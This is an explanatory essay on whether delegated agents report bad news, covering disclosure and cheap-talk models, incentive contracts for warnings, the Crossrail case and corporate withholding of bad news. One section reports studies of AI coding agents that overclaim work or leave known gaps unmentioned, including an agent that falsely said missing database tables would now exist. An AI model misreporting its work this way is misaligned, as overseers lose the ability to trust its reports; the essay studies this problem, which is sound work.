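# Whether delegated agents can be trusted to report bad news to their principals

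## Delegation, bad news and what it means to trust a report

Delegation means giving someone a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. Economists call whoever delegates the task the principal and whoever does it the agent. A principal–agent problem arises when the agent knows things the principal doesn't and wants something different. Much of the theory is about how to pay an agent whose effort nobody can observe. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is No News Bad News?*, objected that the standard model neglects what the agent tells the principal along the way. This matters because the principal often learns how a task went only from the agent, who may lose by admitting that it went badly.

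Suppose a company director puts a project manager in charge of opening a new warehouse on 1 December. The manager chooses the contractors, the order of the work and how much testing to do. This freedom, called discretion, is the reason for having a manager. In early September the stock-control software fails its trial run, and the manager realises that the warehouse can't open before March. He now has private information, because the director, who reads a one-page update every Friday, doesn't know about the trial.

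Their interests diverge too. She wants to hear at once, because she can still extend the lease on the old building and warn her customers in September, but not by late November. His bonus depends on December, and he has a faint hope that a good October will rescue the schedule. If she could watch the trial run herself, or if he lost nothing by telling her, the problem would largely disappear.

### Bad news and its causes

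Bad news here means information that a task has failed, is failing or remains incomplete, whatever the cause. The cause matters because it determines how much the person reporting the news stands to lose. If the software vendor went bankrupt in August, that is bad luck and not the manager's fault. If he put off the trial for six weeks because it was dull work, reporting the delay partly means admitting poor effort. If he skipped an earlier test and signed the certificate anyway, that is misconduct, and a full report would give the director the evidence against him.

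In September the director usually can't tell a lazy manager from an unlucky one, because she hears only that the opening has slipped and either manager would blame the vendor. The unlucky manager is therefore suspected unfairly, so he too has a reason to keep quiet. Punishing every late project would teach unlucky managers to say nothing, but she would excuse the lazy ones if she forgave every delay. She could promise in advance how she will react (economists call a binding promise of this sort a commitment), but she has to do so before she knows which kind of manager she has.

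### Four ways of not saying it

Silence is sending a Friday update that covers the racking, the hiring and the loading bays but leaves out the software. Delay is knowing about the problem on 5 September but not telling the director until 25 November. Softening is writing that there are "some integration issues, which the team is working through". Falsehood is writing that the software passed.

An agent can hide bad news simply by saying nothing. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Delay is hard to detect because the director doesn't know when the manager learned of a problem. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models the same difficulty for companies. Investors don't know whether or when a firm has learned something,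 so the firm may not disclose it immediately. In November the manager can claim that the trouble has only just come to light, and the director can't show otherwise unless the trial run left a dated record. By then the news has lost most of its value to her, because it came too late for her to do much about it.

An agent who softens bad news can still defend every word of the report. Crossrail, a railway under London, offers a documented, if disputed, example. Its central section missed its planned opening in December 2018. According to the London Assembly's *#CROSSFAIL* (2019), emails suggest that the commissioner of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, watered down what the Mayor heard about the risks. Rail Technology Magazine reported that the project's independent reviewer had flagged those risks at least four times, but that the message had changed from "high risk" to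 "on target" by the time it reached the Mayor. MayorWatch, a site that covers London's government, quoted an email in which an official said the commissioner had amended the wording "so that the setbacks appeared less serious".

The project's former chairman also claimed that Transport for London had deleted a warning about insufficient testing time from the Mayor's notes, according to the Press Association's *Warnings over Crossrail delay were ‘removed from briefing notes’* (2019). Transport for London denied the Assembly's allegations, according to Railnews' *Report says Crossrail warnings were ‘watered down’* (2019), and the Mayor declared "every confidence" in the commissioner, according to OnLondon's *Mayor defends TfL chief against Assembly Crossrail criticisms*. The email about the wording is stronger evidence than the chairman's recollection. It shows that someone softened a briefing,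 but not what the Mayor knew from other sources.

### Evidence and cheap talk

A report's value depends on what else the agent could have said. Verifiable evidence is information that the agent can withhold but cannot fake, such as the vendor's dated log of the trial run. Cheap talk is a claim that the agent can make without penalty and nobody can check, such as "the team is confident about December". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats these as the two ends of a scale. When interests conflict sharply, models in which the agent cannot lie predict full disclosure, while models in which the agent can lie without penalty predict messages that carry no information.

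Most reports at work fall somewhere in between. People can misstate what they know, but Kartik lists three things that deter them: a random audit may catch them, falsifying the numbers takes time, and many people dislike lying. In his model, the sender knows his type *t*, a number between 0 and 1, which could stand for the health of the project in the warehouse example. He sends a message whose plain meaning is "my type is *t′*" and bears a lying cost of *kC*(*t′*, *t*). *C* might be (*t′* − *t*)², so that each further step from the truth adds more to the cost than the last. The number *k* scales the cost. At *k* = 0 the message is cheap talk, and as *k* grows without limit the reports approach the truth.

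For every value in between, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a manager who told the literal truth would look worse than he is, and he inflates his report to keep up. But nobody can claim a type above 1, so in the equilibria Kartik studies, senders with high types crowd together on the highest messages, while those with low types reveal themselves through the messages they choose. On a red, amber and green status sheet, projects of quite different health will collect at green, so the director learns least from a favourable report. Kartik's receiver knows how much exaggeration to expect and isn't fooled on average, but a director working with a new manager has to guess how much he exaggerates.

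### Trust as a probability

Under Diego Gambetta's definition, which is common in the social sciences, someone is trustworthy if the probability that he will act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) criticize this definition in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They argue that trust rests on a whole theory of the other person, and that doubts about his competence call for different precautions from doubts about his willingness. They are right about the precautions. But a principal deciding whether to believe a report still needs a single probability, and she can preserve their distinction by deriving it from two others, one for the agent's competence and one for his willingness.

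Let *f* be the failure rate, the share of tasks of this kind that fail. It reflects competence and luck. Let *d* be the disclosure rate, the share of setbacks known to the agent that the agent reports, which is closer to willingness. Assume for the moment that the agent knows about every failure and raises no false alarms. The chance that work reported as fine really is fine is then

(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *f*) + *f*(1 − *d*)).

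Suppose there are a hundred projects and *f* = 0.2. Eighty succeed, and the managers report all eighty as fine. Twenty fail. With *d* = 0.5, the managers admit ten of those failures and report the other ten as fine, so the director receives ninety good reports, of which eighty, or about 0.89, are true. With *d* = 0.9, only two failures are reported as fine, and the share of good reports that are true rises to 80/82, or about 0.98. With *d* = 0, the share is 0.80, the same probability of success she would have assigned to each project without any report.

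| Failure rate | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| *f* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| *f* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

In the table, a manager who fails one time in twenty and never admits it has a trust score of 0.95, while one who fails half the time and admits nine failures in ten has a score of 0.91. A director could believe the first manager's good reports for years and mostly be right, even though he reports success whether or not he succeeds. Candour matters most where failure is common: to reach a trust score of 0.95, the director needs a disclosure rate of about 0.79 when *f* = 0.2 and about 0.95 when *f* = 0.5.

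How high *d* must be depends on the stakes. If a concealed failure would cost the company £900,000, the expected loss after a good report is £100,000 at *d* = 0.5, and it would be worth paying up to that amount for a perfect check. At *d* = 0.9, the expected loss falls to about £22,000.

The simple version makes the agent look more trustworthy than it is in several ways. Suppose that managers notice only ten of the twenty failures and honestly disclose nine of them. The disclosure rate is 0.9, but trust falls to 80/91, or 0.88, because eleven failures are now among the good reports. Even honest managers will pass on a false report if they don't know it is false. A setback confessed on 25 November should also not count towards *d* if the director cares about early warning, and a softened report should count only if she would understand from it that the opening is in danger.

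A single disclosure rate also doesn't show which kinds of failure go unreported. Suppose twelve of the twenty failures come from bad luck, six from poor effort and two from misconduct, and the managers disclose nine of the bad-luck failures, one of the poor-effort failures and none of the misconduct. The rate is still 0.5, but misconduct, a tenth of all the failures, makes up a fifth of the concealed ones, and poor effort makes up half. The director can't easily discover this from experience, because a concealed failure that never surfaces looks to her like a success. Her records will therefore tend to show too low an *f* and too high a *d*.

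### When the agent is a language model

The same vocabulary fits software. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as search or file access. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a system of such agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans a piece of research and creates subagents, each with part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings, which the lead agent combines into an answer. An AI agent that assigns and combines work like this is called an orchestrator. It is both the subagents' principal and the user's agent, much as Transport for London stood between the Crossrail company and the Mayor. In the 2025 system, the orchestrator had to wait for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, so they had little opportunity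 to warn it of problems early.

Unlike the warehouse manager, AI agents leave a log, which helps the principal. The transcript contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results (OpenAI's *Trace grading* calls such a log a "trace"). Even a complete transcript is not the same as the state of the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The closing sentence alone is close to cheap talk. A tool result showing the reservation is much better evidence, but it only helps the principal if somebody checks it.

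Developers rarely follow each step a coding agent takes, so the agent's report becomes the main account of the work, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to repair a database whose tables were missing. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged, and found that the routine discarded every instruction for building a table. Yang and colleagues judge the report separately from the work, since an agent can report accurately on an unfinished task or inaccurately on a successful one.

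Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, give a narrower definition that does not require guessing the agent's intent. An overclaim is a final report of work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. A misleading report either contains an overclaim or leaves a known gap unmentioned. Smyth and colleagues classed 80.4% of the incomplete runs in their file-review tests as misleading, and Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real sessions. For an AI agent, the most likely counterpart to an employee's bonus is training, since, as Yang and colleagues note, current reward signals may favour responses that look complete, while honest self-reporting is harder to measure.

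### Five views

There are five competing views on how a principal can come to believe a report of success. The first is that she can infer bad news from silence, because an agent who had good evidence could have shown it to her. Persuasion games model this kind of verifiable disclosure, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) applies them to markets. The second is that principals can pay for honest warnings, and Levitt and Snyder conclude that contracts must reward agents for coming forward with bad news. The third is that agents should have a duty to report, with concealment penalised separately from the setback itself. Marinovic and Varas (2016) model this threat in *No news is good news* as the risk of litigation for companies that fail to disclose unfavourable information. Supporters of the fourth view, protected reporting, argue that subordinates hide bad news because superiors punish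 it, and that an agent who reports a setback in good faith should be punished less or not at all. The fifth view relies mainly on audits, which check the report against evidence that the agent did not choose.

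## The view that silence gives bad news away

On this view, the director can treat a missing trial log as a sign that the trial went badly, even if her manager isn't honest. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this inference for sellers and buyers. Economists call the argument unraveling.

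### From 100 down to 0

Suppose a project's value lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The agent knows the value and has a document that proves it. He can show the document or say nothing, and he wants the principal to think the value is as high as possible.

If no agent ever shows his document, silence carries no information, and the principal values every project at the average, 50. An agent whose project is worth 80 loses 30 points by keeping quiet, so he shows his document, and so does everyone else above 50. The silent agents then have projects worth between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. An agent whose project is worth 40 benefited from silence when the principal took it to mean 50, but he loses by it now that it means 25. He shows his document too, along with everyone else above 25, and the average falls to 12.5. After six rounds it is below 1. These rounds are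 steps of reasoning, so a principal who has worked through them treats silence as a value of 0 from the start.

The same result follows without reasoning in rounds. Suppose that agents below some cutoff *c* above 0 stay silent. The principal values them at *c*/2, so an agent just below *c* would gain almost *c*/2 by showing his document. The best agents in the silent group would therefore show their documents unless *c* is 0.

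Milgrom's proof also covers vague reports. In it, a seller has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the amount sold. He may conceal the data or report them vaguely, but he can't misstate them. He can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that makes the product look worse than it is. The buyer understands his strategy, so her estimates of the product's value are right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either. If the seller claims only that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she concludes that it only just meets it. By the same reasoning, if a manager writes that at least forty of a hundred tests passed, the director will conclude that exactly forty did.

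The argument assumes that the agent can't forge the evidence, that the principal knows he has it, that showing it costs him nothing, and that she draws the right inference when he doesn't show it. Milgrom acknowledged that his version of verification was extreme, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) points out a less obvious requirement, that there must be a worst possible value. If losses have no limit, the principal's estimate after silence is always some finite number, and agents with worse news than that prefer to say nothing.

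### When disclosure has a price

Suppose the agent loses 5 points by showing the document, perhaps because he needs a week to assemble it. An agent at the cutoff then gets *c* − 5 by showing it and *c*/2 by staying silent. These are equal at *c* = 10, so the worst tenth of projects now stay hidden. If he lost 25 points, half would stay hidden. Robert Verrecchia modelled disclosure costs of this kind for companies in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

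Executives often worry about the future consequences of disclosure. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives about what they tell investors voluntarily. The most common reason for holding back was to avoid setting a precedent that would be hard to continue, which 69.6% agreed with, while 58.8% wanted to protect company secrets. In the warehouse, a manager who attaches a good test log this Friday will look suspicious on the first Friday without one. He may therefore hold back even good news, so the director would be wrong to treat a missing log as an admission of bad news.

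The director's attention is also limited. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable items that fit. Suppose the director's one-page update has room for three of the project's ten workstreams, and the manager picks three that score 90, 85 and 80. She can infer that the software, which was left out, scores no more than 80, but not that it has failed. A longer update would have told her more.

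Adding a second manager in the hope that at least one will speak up can backfire. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, there are conditions under which each sender reveals less the more the others reveal, and an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off.

### When the agent may have nothing to show

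This view depends most on the premise that the principal knows the agent has the evidence. Ronald Dye dropped this premise in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose the project's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent has evidence with probability *p*. Otherwise he has none and can't prove that.

Agents with evidence again stay silent below some cutoff *c*. The silent now include a share 1 − *p* of all agents who know nothing, whose projects are worth 1/2 on average, and a share *pc* who are hiding something, whose projects are worth *c*/2 on average. The principal's estimate after silence is the weighted average

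((1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pc* × *c*/2) / ((1 − *p*) + *pc*).

An agent exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal *c*. Multiplying out gives *pc*² + 2(1 − *p*)*c* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*c* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

With *p* = 0.75, the cutoff is 1/3. Suppose there are 1,200 agents. 300 have no evidence and stay silent. Of the 900 with evidence, 600 have values above 1/3 and disclose them, and the other 300 stay silent. Values average 1/2 among the silent agents without evidence and 1/6 among those hiding it, so the average across all 600 silent agents is 1/3, which equals the cutoff.

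| Chance that the agent has evidence (*p*) | Cutoff, and estimate after silence | Share of silent agents who are hiding | Disclosure rate for values below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 82% |

Even when the director is 99% sure that the manager has the trial log, the manager can withhold the worst 9% of results. Since agents hide everything below the cutoff and nothing above it, they never disclose the worst setbacks at any *p* in the table.

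Dye's principal values silent agents' projects correctly on average but misjudges individual ones. At *p* = 0.75 she values each of them at 1/3, although they average 1/2 when the agent is ignorant and 1/6 when the agent is concealing bad results. An honest manager who has no results yet is therefore undervalued because other managers conceal bad ones.

The bad news an agent withholds also depends on what he wants. Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who cares only about a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests broadly match the investors' does the opposite. When they wrote, nobody had tested the prediction that better-aligned managers disclose more of the extreme news. If it holds, a director should worry more that a loyal manager is hiding moderately bad news than that he is hiding a catastrophe, but only if she already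 knows he is loyal.

### When nobody can check

Without a document, the agent can claim whatever he likes. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case, known as cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the standard example, the state of the project is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal wants to choose an action, such as a level of funding, equal to the state, while the agent wants an action higher by a fixed bias *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one he or she wanted.

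Exact reports aren't credible here, because if the principal believed them, an agent at 0.5 with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. A coarse distinction between "poor" and "good" can be credible. The principal responds to each message with the middle of the range it covers, so if *t* divides the two ranges, her actions are *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. An agent at *t* must be indifferent between these actions, so the action he wants, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between them. This gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

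When the bias *b* is 0.1, the agent reports "poor" below 0.3 and "good" above it. The principal responds to "poor" with an action of 0.15 and to "good" with 0.65. An agent at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either action, so it is indifferent between the two messages. A third message would require a bias below 1/12, but two are enough to cut the principal's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The dividing point falls as the bias rises, reaching 0 when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, no message carries any information.

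As in Kartik's model of lying costs, the favourable report is the vaguer one, since "good" covers 70% of the scale. Silence has no special meaning in this game, because a manager who could have typed "the trial passed" at no risk reveals nothing by not typing it. An AI agent's silence about a gap is just as hard to interpret if the agent could have claimed completeness without penalty. Unraveling happens only if the manager could have attached a log.

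### Unraveling in the laboratory

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory directly in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, a sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver when it was accurate. Senders couldn't lie, showing the number was free, and receivers knew that the sender had it. The design guaranteed every premise except the last, that receivers draw the right inference. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1.

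Instead, senders withheld low numbers, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence. Senders who said they expected generous guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they were responding sensibly to the receivers they faced. For example, suppose receivers guess 2 whenever they see no number. A sender with a 1 gains by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing by doing the same. If both hide, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so the guess is half a point too high on average.

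The excess trust appeared when receivers had no repeated feedback, so principals who regularly learn what silence concealed might become more sceptical. Company directors also have more at stake than laboratory subjects and know more about the person they are dealing with. But receivers in the experiment made the mistake even though they knew the sender had the information, which directors rarely know for certain. A column on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand silence.

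It is hard to tell a naive principal from Dye's sophisticated one. Suppose again that values run from 0 to 100 and every agent has evidence, but that half of all principals take silence at face value and estimate 50, while the other half correctly estimate *c*/2. An agent who can't tell which kind he faces expects silence to produce an average estimate of 25 + *c*/4. Setting that equal to *c* gives a cutoff of 33.3, the same as in Dye's model with *p* = 0.75, so in both cases agents conceal the bottom third of what they know. In Dye's model the principals' estimate after silence is right on average, whereas here it averages 33.3 and the truth averages 16.7. Someone who looked only at what agents disclose couldn't tell the two cases apart.

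### Company managers who wait

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence concerns what managers tell investors. If managers withhold bad news until it passes some threshold but release good news at once, a bad announcement should contain more that investors didn't know, and the share price should move further. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) found this asymmetry in announcements such as dividend changes and managers' revised forecasts, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

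The inference is indirect because the researchers observed prices, not what the managers knew. Commenting on an early draft, FinanceProfessorBlog (2006) suggested that investors may dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. Prices would then fall further on bad news than they rise on good news, even if every manager reported promptly. The dividend evidence has a similar weakness, since a cut may be bigger news than a rise.

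Some earlier research also gives a reason to expect the opposite behaviour, because it found that the threat of lawsuits leads companies to disclose bad news. In Graham and colleagues' survey of executives, 92.1% agreed that voluntary disclosure promotes a reputation for transparent and accurate reporting. Some said in interviews that releasing bad news can help a company if it reduces investors' uncertainty by more than it lowers their expectations. But executives would like these answers to be true of themselves, and the survey didn't compare the answers with what the companies knew at the time.

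Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, tried to get around the problem that withheld news can't be observed. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so the researchers treated short selling beyond what other factors would explain as a sign that a company had bad news it hadn't released. They concluded that managers generally withhold bad news, but less so where the risk of litigation is high and more so where managers have stronger reasons to prop up the share price. The method answers the blog's objection because it doesn't depend on how investors feel about losses. But it works only if short sellers are well informed, and they may sometimes spot trouble before the manager does.

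Together, the price reactions and the short-selling evidence make it more likely than not that managers tend to delay bad news, though neither shows how long a typical manager waits. Their motive is easier to guess. John Campbell, an accounting professor quoted in Terry College of Business' *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, says chief executives wait in the hope that good news will arrive to offset the bad, so that they never have to disclose it. The warehouse manager who faintly hopes for a good October is waiting for the same reason.

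Outside pressure changes how companies conceal bad news as well as how much they conceal. When a pilot programme made it easier to short the shares of some American companies, those companies issued more good-news forecasts but no more bad-news ones, according to *Short sellers and corporate disclosure*. They became more likely to release a bad forecast together with good earnings. Li (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior*, found that managers under such pressure also made bad-news annual reports harder to read. An investor who watched only for silence would have missed both tactics, because these companies did publish the bad news.

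The timing of disclosures can also mislead. In the model by Acharya and colleagues, companies release good news quickly but hold bad news until there is bad news about the whole market, as Peter DeMarzo of Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) explains. Bad market news lowers what investors think of a silent company, so disclosing a moderately bad result can become better for the company than staying silent. Some of the bad news that companies disclose in a downturn may therefore be old.

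### Whether a given principal reads silence correctly

A principal can draw conclusions from a missing document only if she knows when it should exist. Suppose the contract fixes the trial run for 3 September and the vendor sends the manager a dated log that evening. From the next day *p* is close to 1, and an update without the log is alarming. If the director knows only that testing will take place "in the autumn", the same update might come from a manager who has nothing to show yet. It also helps if attaching the log is routine, because the manager then can't cite the effort or the precedent as a reason for leaving it out.

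She then has to check her estimates against what happened. Each time an update omits something for which evidence was due, she can write down the chance that the item is on schedule, and later record whether it came in on time. If she gave fifty such items an average chance of 50% and only 30% came in on time, she is too generous. If 70% did, she is treating harmless omissions as signs of delay. With fifty independent cases the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be chance, but she could learn very little from a gap of 5.

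A director who opens one warehouse every few years will never collect fifty cases of her own, but she can get a rougher indication from her managers' habits. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders judged their receivers accurately, and managers who have worked for her for years probably judge her at least as well. If they keep leaving out middling results that she knows they have and could easily have shown her, they have presumably learned that she lets it pass.

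## The view that honest warnings can be bought

The director can pay her manager for an early warning about the software instead of trying to interpret his silence. If she offered him part of his December bonus for a warning in September, he would have to weigh that certain payment against a faint chance of the full amount. Levitt and Snyder worked out how large such a payment must be and how it affects the agent's willingness to work.

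### The terms of the contract

In their model, the principal first offers a contract. The agent then chooses high or low effort, which she can't observe. Next he receives a private signal *x*, the probability that the project will succeed, and reports a value of *x* to her, truthfully or not. She responds to the report. If the project runs to the end, they both see whether it succeeded, and she pays him.

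Suppose success earns the principal 30 and failure costs her 30. With low effort, the chance of success, *x*, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With high effort, the probability that *x* falls below a given value is the square of that value, so *x* is below 0.5 a quarter of the time instead of half. The average chance of success is 1/2 with low effort and 2/3 with high effort. High effort costs the agent 0.5 more than low effort.

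Both of them are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs. Three constraints limit what she can offer:

- She can't pay him less than a minimum wage, here 0, however badly the project goes. Economists call this limited liability.
- Whatever the value of *x*, he must expect at least as much from reporting it truthfully as from reporting anything else.
- If she wants high effort, it must raise his expected pay by at least the 0.5 that it costs him.

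Limited liability causes much of the trouble. If the manager were rich enough to buy the project from the director, he would bear its losses and cancel it voluntarily when the trial failed.

### Warnings that cost nothing

Suppose first that the principal can't cancel the project and pays the agent only if the project succeeds. High effort raises the chance of success by 1/6, so the payment must be 3 to make the effort worthwhile. On average, the project then returns 10, of which the agent receives 2 and the principal keeps 8.

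Since his pay depends only on the outcome, nothing he reports can reduce it, and he has no reason to lie about *x*. She can therefore use his forecast without paying extra for it, as long as her response doesn't affect whether the project succeeds. Levitt and Snyder call such a response noninterventionist. For example, suppose extending the lease on the director's old building costs 2 and saves her 6 if the new warehouse opens late. The warehouse is late one time in three, so she would only break even by always extending. If she extends only when the manager reports a chance of success below 2/3, she gains 0.59 on average. The extension doesn't change the opening date, so the manager has as much reason to work as before.

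This kind of honesty is fragile, because the manager gains nothing by telling the truth either. A little embarrassment would be enough to keep him quiet. But the director will eventually see the outcome and can compare it with the manager's forecast, so a small bonus for accuracy should persuade the manager to report honestly.

Levitt and Snyder use the same reasoning to explain why principals value independent auditors and outside consultants, who can report a bad result freely because they didn't cause it. This advantage doesn't last, because a consultant who has helped to reorganise a company has a stake in the outcome, and an auditor who missed a fraud has a reason to hide his mistake.

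### Why cancellation makes warnings expensive

The principal often wants a warning so that she can stop the project. In the example, projects with *x* below 0.5 lose money on average. If she could cancel them all and still get high effort, the average return would rise from 10 to 12.5.

Under the old contract, though, a manager whose project she cancels gets nothing. If *x* is 0.3, he expects 0.9 from claiming that all is well and 0 from a warning, so he doesn't warn her. To hear about every project below 0.5, she must pay 1.5 for a warning, because that is what he could expect from continuing a project at exactly 0.5 (half of 3).

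That payment makes him honest but weakens his incentive to work hard. With low effort, half his projects fall below 0.5, and he now collects 1.5 on each of them instead of an average of 0.75. High effort raises his expected pay by only 0.25, which doesn't cover its cost of 0.5. To restore high effort, she has to double both payments, to 6 for success and 3 for a warning. His average pay rises from 2 to 4.25, and she keeps 8.25. The warnings add 2.5 to the project's average return, but 2.25 of that goes to his pay.

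Honest warnings cost so much because cancelling a project destroys evidence. The outcome of a finished project is some evidence of how hard the manager worked. If the director cancels it, she will never know whether it would have succeeded, so she can't tell a lazy manager's warning from an unlucky one's. Less drastic responses also obscure the evidence, though not as much. If she sends in extra programmers and the warehouse opens on time, she can't tell how much of the credit belongs to the manager.

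Levitt and Snyder prove that the order of the payments (6 for success, 3 for a warning, 0 for an unannounced failure) holds generally, in that no contract with a different order does better. The agent has a reason to work only if success pays more than a warning, and a reason to speak up only if a warning pays more than an unannounced failure.

The principal could also stop trying to motivate effort. If she pays the minimum wage whatever happens, the agent gains nothing from lying or from working hard. He puts in low effort and reports *x* honestly, she cancels every project below 0.5, and she keeps 7.50.

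| Contract | Pay for success | Pay for a warning | Average return | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, no warnings | 3 | none | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| High effort, cancel below 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 12.50 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| High effort, cancel below 0.36 | 4.26 | 1.53 | 12.02 | 2.91 | 9.12 |
| Low effort, flat pay, cancel below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 |

(Figures are rounded.) When she cancels below 0.5, high effort leaves her only 0.75 better off than low effort. When she couldn't cancel, it left her 8 better off, because projects run with low effort only broke even. High effort is worth less once she can cancel because some of it goes into projects she then stops. It also costs more to elicit. Levitt and Snyder suggest that the value of early bad news partly explains why many firms tie pay only weakly to results.

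### Promising to let some losing projects run

The third contract in the table is the best of the four, even though the principal knowingly lets some projects run at a loss. She promises to cancel only when *x* is below 0.36. The payment for a warning then has to match what the agent would expect to earn by continuing when *x* is 0.36, so it falls from 50% to 36% of the payment for success. More of his pay depends on the outcome, so she can reduce both payments and still get high effort.

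About 12% of projects have *x* between 0.36 and 0.5. Continuing them loses nearly 4 each on average, or 0.48 when spread over all projects, but lowers the principal's average wage bill by 1.34. Levitt and Snyder prove that if she wants high effort, she always gains from some restraint in cancelling projects. Continuing a project just below the break-even point loses almost nothing, while cancelling it still weakens the agent's incentive to work. But she should always cancel the worst projects, since they are almost certain to fail however hard the agent worked.

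The director may find her promise hard to keep. Suppose the manager reports that *x* is 0.4. The project will lose 6 on average, and the director would be about 6.2 better off breaking her promise and cancelling it. A manager who expects this will report something above 0.5 instead. Levitt and Snyder conclude that if she can't commit herself, a contract that gets him to report *x* truthfully must have her cancel every project with *x* below 0.5.

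In that case she may prefer not to ask for warnings. If high effort cost the agent an extra 0.6 instead of 0.5, she would do best by rewarding success and learning nothing until the end, which would let her keep 7.60. She would keep 7.50 with flat pay, and 7.40 by paying for warnings and cancelling below 0.5. If she could still commit to a cutoff of 0.36, she would keep about 8.5.

Levitt and Snyder describe several ways for a principal to limit her own ability to intervene. She can let the agent decide when to stop, paying him 4.26 for a success and 1.53 for a project he closes himself. He will then close exactly those projects whose chance of success is below 0.36, so she doesn't need a forecast. She can move the team to a separate site with its own budget (a "skunk works"). Or she can have too many other projects to interfere much in this one.

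A vaguer report can also replace the promise. Suppose the manager may report only "stop" or "go". The director can't tell which "go" projects are at 0.4, and the "go" projects average a 73% chance of success, so she willingly lets them all run. She therefore has to cancel everything below 0.5 only if she learns *x* exactly. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, vagueness was a drawback that the principal had to accept. Here it removes her temptation to interfere, but only until she asks to see the log of the software trial.

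Levitt and Snyder also note that she could do even better by cancelling at random. Suppose she cancels nine out of ten projects that the agent reports as below 0.5, lets the tenth run, and pays him 30 if it succeeds. A one-in-ten chance of 30 is worth the same to him as 3 for certain, so he has the same incentive to work as when she never cancelled. His average pay returns to 2, and she keeps 10.25. But a company seems unlikely to give a manager its entire gain from a project he had written off. A manager who disliked risk would also value the lottery at much less than its average payout.

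The evidence for the model is thin. Levitt and Snyder acknowledge that they could relate it to real organisations only through anecdotes. One of their better examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement, in which workers who identify a problem also devise the solution and earn a reward for it. Managers don't take the problem away from them, so the result still reflects the workers' own effort.

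Their account of the police is less convincing. They suggest that police departments punish mistakes severely, and so hear little bad news, because a chief or mayor gains relatively little from knowing what goes on. Yet their introduction cites the police beating of Rodney King, which eventually led to riots in Los Angeles, as a case where early warning would have been valuable. If they can explain a department's silence only by assuming that its chief had little to gain from the news, the example gives their model little support.

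### When pay depends on the boss's opinion

Levitt and Snyder's contract requires an outcome that both sides can observe. Both can check whether a warehouse opened on 1 December, but much office work, such as a market forecast or a supplier assessment, has no clear result for years. The supervisor has to judge such work by comparing it with what she already believes. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this kind of subjective evaluation gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, and that the incentive arises from the firm's need to motivate effort.

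Suppose a project is equally likely to be on schedule or late. If the manager investigates, he is right 80% of the time, while the director's hunch is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The director can't observe the truth, so she pays the manager a bonus when his report matches her hunch. If he knows nothing about her hunch, he should investigate and report what he finds, because his findings match it 62% of the time and a blind guess matches it only half the time.

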